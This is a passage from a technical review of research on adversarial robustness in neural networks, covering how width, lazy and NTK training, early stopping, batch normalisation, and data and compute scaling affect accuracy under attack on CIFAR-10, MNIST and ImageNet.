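Wu and colleagues concluded that the local Lipschitz constant scales as the square root of the width. The lemma does not establish this, because it gives only an upper bound. An upper bound can rise with width even if the gradient stays constant, as it does in the two-layer example with $\beta^2=2/m$.

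The lemma also requires $R/\sqrt m+\epsilon$ to be below a small constant divided by $H^6(\log m)^3$. For 34 layers, $H^6$ is about 1.5 billion, so the lemma covers only perturbations far smaller than those in any attack on images. The WideResNets in the experiments also use batch normalisation, which the lemma leaves out. Because batch normalisation standardises each signal, multiplying the weights just before it by a constant leaves its output almost unchanged, so the size of the starting weights matters much less in those networks.

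A direct measurement of local steepness gives better evidence. During TRADES training on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues recorded the largest loss gradient across the ten steps of each attack, measured in the norm that matches a maximum-norm attack. Wider networks generally had larger values throughout training. This supports their claim that the wider networks were locally steeper, but it does not show that the lemma explains why, or how much of the increase comes from larger scores, which would also bring larger margins.

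### Average sensitivity

Zhu and colleagues studied the average effect of random perturbations. They draw $\delta$ uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ and take the expected size of the first-order change in the output, $\nabla f(x)^\top\delta$, over inputs, perturbations and starting weights. This is the average sensitivity, and lower is better. (They call it "perturbation stability", but it is not the quantity that Wu and colleagues call by that name.)

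For lazy training, they derived upper bounds under three common ways of choosing the starting weights. The network has $H$ layers, width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs. The table lists the variances for the first, middle and last layers, and the bounds omit constant factors.

| Initialisation | Variances | Bound on average sensitivity divided by $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/d,\;1/m,\;1/m$ | $\left(\sqrt{H^3m/d}\;e^{-m/H^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\right)2^{-(H-2)/2}$ |
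| He | $2/d,\;2/m,\;2/m$ | $\sqrt{H^3m/d}\;e^{-m/H^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ |
| Tangent kernel | $2/m,\;2/m,\;1/o$ | $\sqrt{H^3m/o}\;e^{-m/H^3}+1$ |

In each bound, the first term rises with width while $\sqrt m$ dominates, then falls once the exponential dominates. At large widths, the part of the bound that remains does not depend on $m$. Zhu and colleagues describe the rise as the underparametrised regime and the fall as the overparametrised one. But the peak is at $m=H^3/2$, which is 4 units for two layers and 500 for ten, and this formula does not include the number of training examples.

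These bounds are upper limits, so the objection to Wu and colleagues' lemma also applies here. A bound that rises and then falls does not prove that sensitivity does the same. In the two-layer calculation, the mean squared gradient has no peak under any of the three initialisations. The bounds do show that average sensitivity need not grow with width in very wide lazy networks.

Under LeCun initialisation, depth affects the bound mostly by changing the scale of the network's output. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, so a ten-layer network gets a factor of 1/16. Each additional layer also multiplies the network's initial output by about 0.71, because a ReLU layer with these weights halves the energy of the signal. Zhu and colleagues note that this shrinkage makes deep networks hard to train.

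They tested the predictions on MNIST, using fully connected networks with five depths from 2 to 10 layers and eleven widths, doubling from 16 to 16,384 units. With He initialisation, the weights moved little relative to their starting size, and less in wider networks, as lazy training requires. At all five depths, average sensitivity rose with width and then fell. The two-layer result fits the formula poorly because the formula predicts a peak at a width of 4 units, narrower than any network they trained, although the constants it omits could shift that peak.

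All of these networks had ordinary training, and the perturbations were random. For a network with a single output, a random perturbation changes the output by about $0.8\,\epsilon\|\nabla f\|/\sqrt d$ on average, to first order, whereas an attacker can achieve a change of $\epsilon\|\nabla f\|$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the attacker's change is about 35 times larger. This ratio is the same at every width, so average sensitivity can still be useful for comparing widths. But it uses the gradient only at the clean image, so it misses steeper regions nearby that an attack could reach. It also does not account for the margin, so it cannot be used to predict how many images an attack would cause the network to misclassify.

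### Training that moves the weights

Zhu and colleagues also analysed non-lazy training, in which the weights move far from their starting values relative to their initial size. Very small starting weights produce it, for example a standard deviation of $1/m^2$ in every layer. For a two-layer network with a standard deviation of $m^{-c}$, where $c\ge1.5$ and $m$ is much larger than $n^2$, they proved that early in training the average sensitivity divided by $\epsilon$ is at most of order

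$$\frac{\sqrt{n\log m}+n}{m^{c-1}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^3m}}+\frac{1}{m^{c-1/2}}\right).$$

This bound falls as the network widens, with no initial rise. In the MNIST experiments, two-layer networks with such small starting weights were less sensitive than lazy ones and became steadily less sensitive as width increased.

The theorem supports width less strongly than it appears to, because its bound describes a stage at which a very wide network still outputs almost zero for typical inputs and has not yet fitted labels of ordinary size. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, so for an input of length 1 the magnitude of the output cannot exceed the length of the gradient. If the gradient goes to zero as the network widens, so does the output.

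The experiment leaves a similar doubt because, at the largest width, the starting weights had a standard deviation of about $4\times10^{-9}$. A low average sensitivity could mean that such a network became a smooth classifier or that it learned very little. Zhu and colleagues' measure excludes the network's ability to learn, which is a serious drawback for comparing classifiers, although they consider it an advantage.

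### Worst-case attacks on lazy networks

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, give a better reason to think that moving the weights matters. Their two-layer network has output weights of ±1 and hidden weights of variance 1, and its sum is multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$, so the mean squared gradient starts at $d/2$ for every width. They call a network lazy if every hidden weight vector stays within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its starting value, for some constant $C_0$.

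They proved that, for any fixed input of length 1, three properties hold with high probability for all lazy networks at once: the output is at most a constant, the gradient is at least $\sqrt d/4$, and the gradient changes little within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$. A single gradient step of that length is therefore enough to flip the prediction, so every lazy network has a robust error of at least 90% under perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. Adversarial training cannot avoid this if it leaves the weights in the lazy region.

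The proof requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If the unknown constants are set to 1, no width satisfies both bounds until $d$ reaches about 3 million, so the theorem has little direct bearing on small images. The experiments are more persuasive. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues trained networks to separate handwritten 0s from 1s, with widths from 1,000 to 100,000 and images of 25 to 784 pixels. The smallest perturbation that changed a prediction shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

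They then used adversarial training and pulled the weights back into a chosen region after every step. With 784 pixels and perturbations of length 0.2, the networks became completely robust to PGD once the weight vectors could move slightly further than about $25/\sqrt m$. Below that distance, robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. For a width of $m = 1{,}000$, the threshold is about 0.8, or 3% of the length of a typical starting weight vector. In this simple task, the limit on movement, rather than width alone, caused the vulnerability.

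*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial width reaches a small robust training loss near its random starting weights. This seems to contradict the theorem of Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, which applies to any fixed input, including training inputs. Both results can hold only if they differ in the scale of the weights, how far the weights may move or the size of the attack. A small robust training loss does not guarantee robustness on new inputs.

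### Early stopping

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved that very wide lazy networks can be as robust as any estimator, up to a constant factor, if training stops at the right time. They study regression with ordinary training. The $n$ inputs are drawn from the $d$-dimensional unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero, and each label is $f^*(x)$ plus noise. The target $f^*$ has smoothness $s$, which for whole numbers means roughly that its derivatives up to order $s$ have a bounded mean square. An attacker may move an input $x$ to any $x'$ within Euclidean distance $r$, and the adversarial risk of an estimator $\hat f$ is the expected value of the largest $|\hat f(x')-f^*(x)|^2$ the attacker can cause.

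For the least favourable target of this smoothness, the lowest risk that any estimator can achieve is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The second term is the usual error in learning from $n$ noisy examples. The first term would remain even if $f^*$ were known, because the attack can change the correct answer.

In the limit of infinite width, the network follows a fixed kernel. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs $X$, and $Y$ the vector of labels. After training for time $t$, the network outputs

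$$\hat f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-tK/n}\big)Y .$$

By time $t$, training has fitted a share $1-e^{-\kappa t/n}$ of the labels' component along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$. This share is 99% when $\kappa t/n=5$ and 1% when $\kappa t/n=0.01$. Smooth patterns generally have larger eigenvalues than rough ones, so the network fits the smooth part of the labels first and much of the noise later.

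Hou and colleagues proved that stopping training at $t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ achieves the best possible rate for adversarial risk when $s>d/2$. They split this risk into the clean error and how much the fitted function varies within the attacker's reach $r$. The average squared variation is at most a constant times $r^{2\min(1,s)}$ times the squared Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a function and its derivatives. Stopping at $t^*$ keeps this norm bounded and still gives the best rate for the clean error.

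A real network follows the kernel closely only if it is wide enough. The theorem's bound on the difference between the two shrinks only like $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\log m}$, which drops below 1 at a width of about 24 million, ignoring constants. The bound may be very pessimistic, but it means the theorem gives no practical guidance on how wide a network should be.

If training continues instead, the network approaches the interpolating function with the smallest norm. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Hou and colleagues proved that this function's adversarial risk is at least of order $\log(nr^d)$ if $nr^d$ grows without limit. The same bound holds for the network once training time exceeds $n^{1+6/d}$. As in Peng and Yang's result on interpolation, the attacker can exploit the worst noise among the roughly $nr^d$ training points within reach. The largest of $k$ Gaussian noise values is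 about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$, so the squared error is about $9\sigma^2$ with 100 points in reach and $18\sigma^2$ with 10,000.

Adding narrow spikes to the kernel can make an interpolating estimator's clean error go to zero as the amount of data grows, but Hou and colleagues proved that its adversarial risk still diverges.

The simulations used a noisy sine curve, a five-dimensional version of it, and a medical dataset with ten variables. In all three, adversarial risk fell and then rose as training continued. It rose drastically on the sine curve and levelled off at a high value on the other two. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, showed the same rise and developed sharp peaks at the noisy points.

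This mechanism probably does not explain overfitting on images. With $r=0.1$ and ten dimensions, $r^d$ is $10^{-10}$, so a training set needs roughly 10 billion points for an attack on one point to reach even one other. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so an attack on one image will not reach many others unless the images fill an extremely low-dimensional part of that space.

Hou and colleagues' result is compatible with Wang, Mianjy and colleagues' proof that lazy networks are vulnerable, because the two analyses start from different functions. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues start from a random function with a gradient of order $\sqrt d$, which lazy training cannot remove. Hou and colleagues subtract one of two identical subnetworks from the other, so the initial output and its gradient are zero. They also hold $d$ fixed as the data grow, so any dependence on dimension is hidden in the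 constants.

### Long adversarial training in very wide networks

Hou and colleagues' analysis does not cover adversarial training. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, studied adversarial training in the same infinite-width limit and also found that training for too long is harmful. With squared loss, the formula for the trained network is almost the same as for ordinary training, but a matrix $\Xi(t)$ replaces the training time. In effect, each training example has its own training time, which increases faster the more strongly the attack perturbs that example.

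As training time $t$ goes to infinity, however, the exponential term vanishes, and the network becomes the one that ordinary training would have produced. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in adversarial training.

The result depends on strong simplifications. Fu and Wang replace the fixed perturbation ball with an attack whose strength depends on a step size, and they assume that the perturbations are small. They also evaluate the linearised network's kernel at the clean training images, not the perturbed ones. This makes it less surprising that the final network is the same as one trained without an attack.

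They tested the idea on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images by tuning the clocks directly to maximise robustness on held-out images. The table shows accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$ for fully connected networks.

| Layers | Finite width, adversarial training | Infinite width, trained to the end | Infinite width, tuned clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| 5 | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
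| 10 | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |

At three layers, the infinitely wide network goes from almost no robustness to nearly that of the finite network, with no change in width. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of stopping time, because the stopping times were tuned using adversarial examples and could differ for each training image and class.

Wu and colleagues' experiments partly support this account. When they used the original TRADES learning-rate schedule, robust accuracy fell late in training because stability fell, while clean accuracy did not fall. But their wider networks already had a larger robustness penalty during training, so overfitting cannot fully explain these networks' lower stability.

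### Width and shortcut connections

The ten-layer finite network in the table scored 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) offers a possible explanation. It analyses the early stage of adversarial training in networks with random weights, using a penalty much like the one in TRADES. The theory requires large widths but makes no assumption about the data distribution.

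In a plain ReLU network whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/m$, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by $\sigma_w^2/2$ as it passes backwards. Starting with $\sigma_w^2=2$ makes this factor 1, so the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes. Adversarial training then shrinks the weights, and after $t$ steps the factor is

$$1-\frac{Ct}{m},$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the attack. The reduction is inversely proportional to width. Suppose the factor falls to 0.8 in a 20-layer network. The squared gradient reaching the first layer is then $0.8^{20}$, or about 1% of its value at the last layer. At twice the width, the factor would be 0.9 and about 12% would remain.

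In a residual network, the shortcut connections that carry each block's input forward change the factor to $1+\sigma_w^2/2$. This is never below 1, so the gradient does not vanish however much the weights shrink. Kumano and colleagues checked the prediction for plain networks on MNIST with $\epsilon=0.3$. A 20-layer network fit the training data at width 512 but not at width 256. With ordinary training, networks of every depth and width they tried reached high accuracy.

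Shortcuts do not remove every reason for width. Kumano and colleagues measured capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, which weights each parameter by its influence on the output. In plain networks it changes during early adversarial training like

$$H-\frac{tH^2}{m},$$

up to constants. Depth increases the initial capacity but also makes it decline faster, and width slows the decline. Keeping the same balance when depth doubles requires four times the width. They derived a related result for residual networks.

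This argument for width concerns whether training can succeed, whereas the law of robustness concerns how smooth a fitted function can be. It is hard to apply to the WideResNets in the CIFAR-10 experiments, because their shortcuts should keep gradients from vanishing even when the networks are narrow. Huang, Lu and colleagues also found that deep, narrow versions were more robust than shallow, wide ones at equal computation. The theory assumes that the weights still behave like independent Gaussian values, which holds only early in training, and Kumano and colleagues found that some of its predictions diverge from measurements as training continues.

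## What large adversarially trained networks achieve

Kumano and colleagues' theory explains why adversarial training can fail in a deep plain network that is too narrow. Mądry and colleagues had seen such failures in a much shallower network in 2017, in the experiments that made wide networks the default choice. Researchers have since trained far larger networks, and robust accuracy has kept rising. But most of them added layers, training images and computation along with width, so their results are mainly evidence about overall scale rather than width alone.

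### Widening small networks

The smallest MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They made wider networks by repeatedly doubling all three numbers, which roughly quadruples the parameters each time and leaves the depth unchanged. After training on PGD attacks with $\epsilon=0.3$, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

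Their geometric explanation is that a simple boundary may separate the images of two classes, but one that also stays outside the ball around every image has to be more complicated. A network that cannot represent such a boundary can still keep its predictions stable by ignoring the input.

Larger networks did learn, and robust accuracy in this series jumped from about 10% to about 90%. Bubeck and Sellke later compared this jump with their law. A network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% under a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

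On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with one with ten times as many channels, and so about 100 times as many parameters. The wide network fitted the adversarial training images better. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

They also found that extra width helped against one-step attacks after ordinary training. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated this part of the work with 26 small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had between about 10,000 and a million parameters, and all had ordinary training. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, though some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. Borji's main measure averages clean and robust accuracy, so part of the trend comes from better clean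 accuracy. When he divided by clean accuracy, the trend was weaker but still there. The networks also differed in filter size and spacing, so the study does not isolate the effect of width.

Measurements like these depend heavily on the attack. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks of relative width 1 and 16 under a Euclidean PGD attack and found the wider one 10.14 points more accurate. After corrections for vanishing gradients and for kinks in the activation function, the advantage fell to 0.41 points. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) likewise found that extra filters helped against simple gradient-based attacks but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack. But attack failures cannot explain all of the benefit of width in adversarial training, because Wu and colleagues'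 widest network kept its lead under four attacks once they had retuned the penalty.

### Deeper networks on ImageNet

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) made networks deeper by adding residual blocks. With adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 2.4 points, while the same change in ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. In ordinary training, clean accuracy had nearly stopped improving at 200 layers, but robust accuracy in adversarial training was still rising at 638. The adversarially trained 638-layer network also had a clean accuracy of 68.7%, about 6 points higher than the 152-layer one. Xie and Yuille suspect that even a 152-layer network underfits adversarial images.

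Their robust accuracies are not comparable with AutoAttack figures. The evaluation allowed a large perturbation of 16/255 and 2,000 attack steps, but the attack had to push each image towards one randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error.

Adding layers also adds parameters and computation, so the experiment does not show that depth is a better use of resources than width. However, Huang, Lu and colleagues' comparison at equal computation did favour depth.

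A larger network may also need a stronger attack during training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained transformers on ImageNet. These networks divide an image into patches and combine information across them. At first, the larger XCiT-L12 was less accurate than the smaller XCiT-M12 under one of AutoAttack's component attacks. After training with a two-step attack, XCiT-L12 had a robust accuracy of 47.60%, higher than the smaller model's. As with the penalty weight, a training setting that suits a small network can make a larger one look worse than it is.

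### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from image-generating models. With so many images available, a network could see nearly every one only once. They then fitted the formula

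$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $L$ is the TRADES loss, with a penalty weight of 5, on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second the loss from having too little data. $E$ would remain even if both were unlimited.

In the full formula, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues generated images at seven levels of quality, and the formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images left out of the fit.

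Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. This is more than the usual estimate of $6ND$ for language models because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image, and each training step includes a ten-step attack.

Training compute depends on the product of network size $N$ and the number of training images $D$, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network must train on fewer images. With good synthetic data, the best $N$ grows as the 0.48th power of the budget and the best $D$ as the 0.52th power. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the best network is therefore about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images. For the poorest synthetic images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so the same increase in budget means a network about 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as many images.

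All the fits implied that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation spent on it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.69%. For the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59%. With a much larger budget they trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images, and it reached 73.71%. (Going from 70 to 82 layers at this width adds 49 million parameters, so the 94-layer network should have about 365 million.)

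### Too large for the budget

The 79-million-parameter network beat one twice as wide, but this does not show that width harms robustness, because the smaller network also trained on more images. Both networks had the same amount of computation, and the smaller one needs less per image, so it could train on about 3.4 times as many.

According to the formula, increasing $N$ at a fixed $D$ always lowers the loss. A network is "too large for its training budget" when the same computation would have lowered the loss more if used to train on more images. The remedy is to train it for longer or to choose a smaller one. If width itself harmed robustness, a wide network would do worse than a narrow one even with the same images, the same number of passes over them and a well-chosen penalty weight. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network has a widening factor of 16, the same as the network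 they called too large.

Choosing the wrong size also adds little computation. They estimate that a network half the best size for a given compute budget needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, training on about 2.2 times as many images.

The formula is a weak test of whether width can do harm, because the term $A/N^a$ can only fall as $N$ grows. Any harm would show up only as a poor fit, and the fit was good. The formula also has no separate term for width, although the eight networks varied in both width (widening factors of 4, 12 and 16) and depth (28 to 82 layers). Bartoldson and colleagues used the same penalty weight for every network. If wider networks need a larger one, as Wu and colleagues found with much less data, the fit understates what the largest networks could achieve.

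### Limits to scaling

The formula also implies that CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. To see whether people do better, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the WideResNet-94-16 got wrong. Assuming that people would correctly classify all the images the network got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class clearly enough to count as valid. Some of these images plainly looked like another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%.

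They estimate that reaching human accuracy by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations. Training their best network took a little over $10^{21}$.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, were more pessimistic still. They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters on CIFAR-10, varying the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs also used a million synthetic images. They took the best network at each level of computation $C$ and fitted

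$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy}=50.86\times C^{0.01}.$$

Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%.

Bartoldson and colleagues' later record tests this estimate. One of Debenedetti and colleagues' largest networks, a WideResNet-70-16, scored 59.92% after 400 epochs, or about 20 million images if an epoch is 50,000. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 is about 1.4 times as large and was trained on 25 times as many images, so it needed about 34 times as much computation. The formula predicts a gain of about 2 points, but the actual difference was almost 14.

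Some of that difference comes from the training code. The same recipe scored 63.58% in the paper that introduced it, a result Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce. Measured from 63.58%, the gain is still about 10 points, most likely because the WideResNet-94-16 was trained with 300 million distinct synthetic images and Debenedetti and colleagues' networks with at most one million. In their own experiments, accuracy rose faster with computation when the networks had synthetic images, and network size mattered more. Their exponent of 0.01 is therefore best treated as an estimate for training with limited data.

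### The records in 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard is the usual reference for records. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed its 186 networks in July. The top network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. It is a WideResNet-94-16, the same design that Bartoldson and colleagues used, with an addition called MeanSparse that removes small variations in the network's internal signals after training. It leads their network by 1.57 points without being larger.

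For ImageNet at 4/255, the leader was Swin-L, a transformer with about 200 million parameters that also used MeanSparse. Its robust accuracy was 62.12% and its clean accuracy 78.80%. Both leaders are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary networks, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

The leaderboard is incomplete, and its newest network dates from 2024. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at the same perturbation size, almost nine points above Swin-L. Their network, ViT-g, is a transformer with a billion parameters. They trained it on more than a billion captioned web images, using a separate text model to turn the captions into training targets.

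They made this computationally feasible by splitting training into two stages. In the long first stage, the network trained on images at half the usual height and width, under a one-step attack. The short second stage used full-size images and a three-step attack. In a test with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%.

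The ImageNet record comes from increasing network size about fivefold and the number of images about a thousandfold, so it does not show how much each change contributed. ViT-g is also only a tenth of the minimum size that Bubeck and Sellke speculated a robust ImageNet network would need.

Comparing leaderboard entries by size is also risky because their training usually differs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the other three, including Swin-L, which trained for 300 epochs with stronger image augmentation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that minor changes to the training scheme and the architecture, above all replacing a transformer's first layer with a few convolutions, significantly affected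 robustness.

### Network size, training length and data

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, come closer to separating these causes. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, just below the leaderboard's best, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%. They varied network size and training length separately, using 50 million synthetic images:

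| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

ViT-L/2 has twice as many layers as ViT-B/2 and is a third wider. Each of its training steps took about 3.3 times as long, so the training runs in the second and third rows used roughly the same compute. The smaller network with longer training did slightly better, which agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' result for WideResNets. But the best result needed both the larger network and longer training.

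The choice of training images had a much larger effect than either. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network, ViT-B/2, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with only the real CIFAR-10 images and 73.77% with 90% synthetic images. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so the effect may be smaller for convolutional networks.

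In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) also concluded that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10. They constructed a theoretical example in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes exponentially more data. In real datasets, they found faint patterns that help an ordinary classifier but are useless to a robust one. An attack can erase or reverse a pattern that changes each pixel by less than $\epsilon$, so a robust classifier has to rely on stronger patterns, which may take many more examples to learn.

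This could also explain why width brought only modest gains in earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. A wider network may be able to represent a better robust classifier, but 50,000 training images may be too few to learn it. The law of robustness concerns how smoothly a network can fit its training data, so it does not address this problem.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with visible changes, such as geometric patterns, blur and altered artistic style. Robustness to these changes improved more with network size than with training data. The share of previously correct answers that the changes turned wrong fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and by 3.2 for each tenfold increase in training data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so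 neither figure isolates the effect of size or data alone. The models were neither trained against small worst-case perturbations nor tested on them, so the results have little bearing on adversarial training.

### Language models

Attacks on language models alter the text of a prompt instead of pixel values. Zimmerli and colleagues also summarise research that found larger language models do not consistently resist such attacks better without adversarial training. With adversarial training, extra computation still helps attackers more than defenders at any fixed model size. But defence improves faster in larger models, which might eventually give defenders the advantage.

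These findings come from comparing language models of different sizes, so they cannot show how width alone affects robustness. Developers usually make a model larger by adding layers and widening them at the same time, and they often train the larger model on more text as well.

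## The case that batch normalisation makes networks vulnerable

The WideResNets in the width experiments contain batch normalisation, so those experiments cannot show whether the layer itself affects robustness. The case against batch normalisation rests mainly on comparisons between pairs of networks, one with the layer and one without. Nearly all of these networks were trained without adversarial images.

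### Networks with and without the layer

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared such pairs on several image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They mostly used VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers designed before batch normalisation. Residual networks were developed alongside batch normalisation, so removing it from them may disrupt other parts of the design. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD.

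| Dataset | Network | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VGG, 8 layers | 92.6 | 94.5 | 27.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 8 layers | 87.9 | 88.7 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet (top five) | VGG, 16 layers | 90.4 | 91.5 | 32.8 | 22.0 |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by 1 or 2 points in every pair and lowered accuracy under attack by 5 to 17. The WideResNet "without" it still has one batch normalisation layer, just before the final classification, and relies on carefully chosen starting weights elsewhere. The ImageNet figures count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. When only the top class counts, batch normalisation lowered the ImageNet networks' accuracy under attack by 2 to 4 points.

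Galloway and colleagues used small perturbations. They set the size after standardising the pixel values, and on the usual scale it comes to about 4/255 for SVHN, 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6/255 for ImageNet.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon, in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern with perturbations of 1/255. Adding batch normalisation to a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy under PGD from 49.3% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.2% to 0.5% on ImageNet. A larger perturbation can only reduce these figures, so at 4/255, the smaller of the two usual sizes for ImageNet, an ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness with or without batch normalisation. The large losses appear only under attacks weak enough that an undefended network still classifies some of the attacked images correctly.

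Results on random noise are less consistent. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, batch normalisation lowered the accuracy of a 13-layer VGG network from 64.5% to 43.6%. It added only about 2 points of error on average across 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and low contrast. On noisy ImageNet images, the 16-layer network was nearly 5 points more accurate with batch normalisation than without it.

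Galloway and colleagues tested whether PGD fails more often against networks without batch normalisation, which would make them look more robust than they are. They computed perturbations on one ImageNet network and applied them to another. Perturbations from an 11-layer VGG network with batch normalisation left the version without it at 58.8% accuracy, while perturbations from the unnormalised version left the normalised one at 42.4%. They concluded that the difference in robustness was real.

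But that comparison changes both the network that generates the perturbations and the network attacked. When the perturbations came from a network without batch normalisation, 13-layer targets were 37.8% accurate without batch normalisation and 42.9% accurate with it. When they came from a network with batch normalisation, the figures were 58.2% and 45.0%. Averaged over both sources, accuracy with and without batch normalisation differed by no more than a percentage point for the 16-layer and 19-layer targets. Benz and colleagues also found that perturbations from networks without batch normalisation transfer better in general, which would explain much of the asymmetry.

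Better evidence comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which avoids the vanishing gradients that can make PGD fail. Under this attack, Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 scored 49.2% without batch normalisation and 36.6% with it. These scores are almost the same as those under PGD.

### Weight decay as a substitute

Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested that networks with batch normalisation need less regularisation of other kinds. Galloway and colleagues examined what this advice does to robustness. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, with batch normalisation on one hidden layer or none. Some of the networks also had weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. These are the accuracies under an iterative attack of size 0.1:

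| | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| Weight decay | 87.9% | 66.2% |

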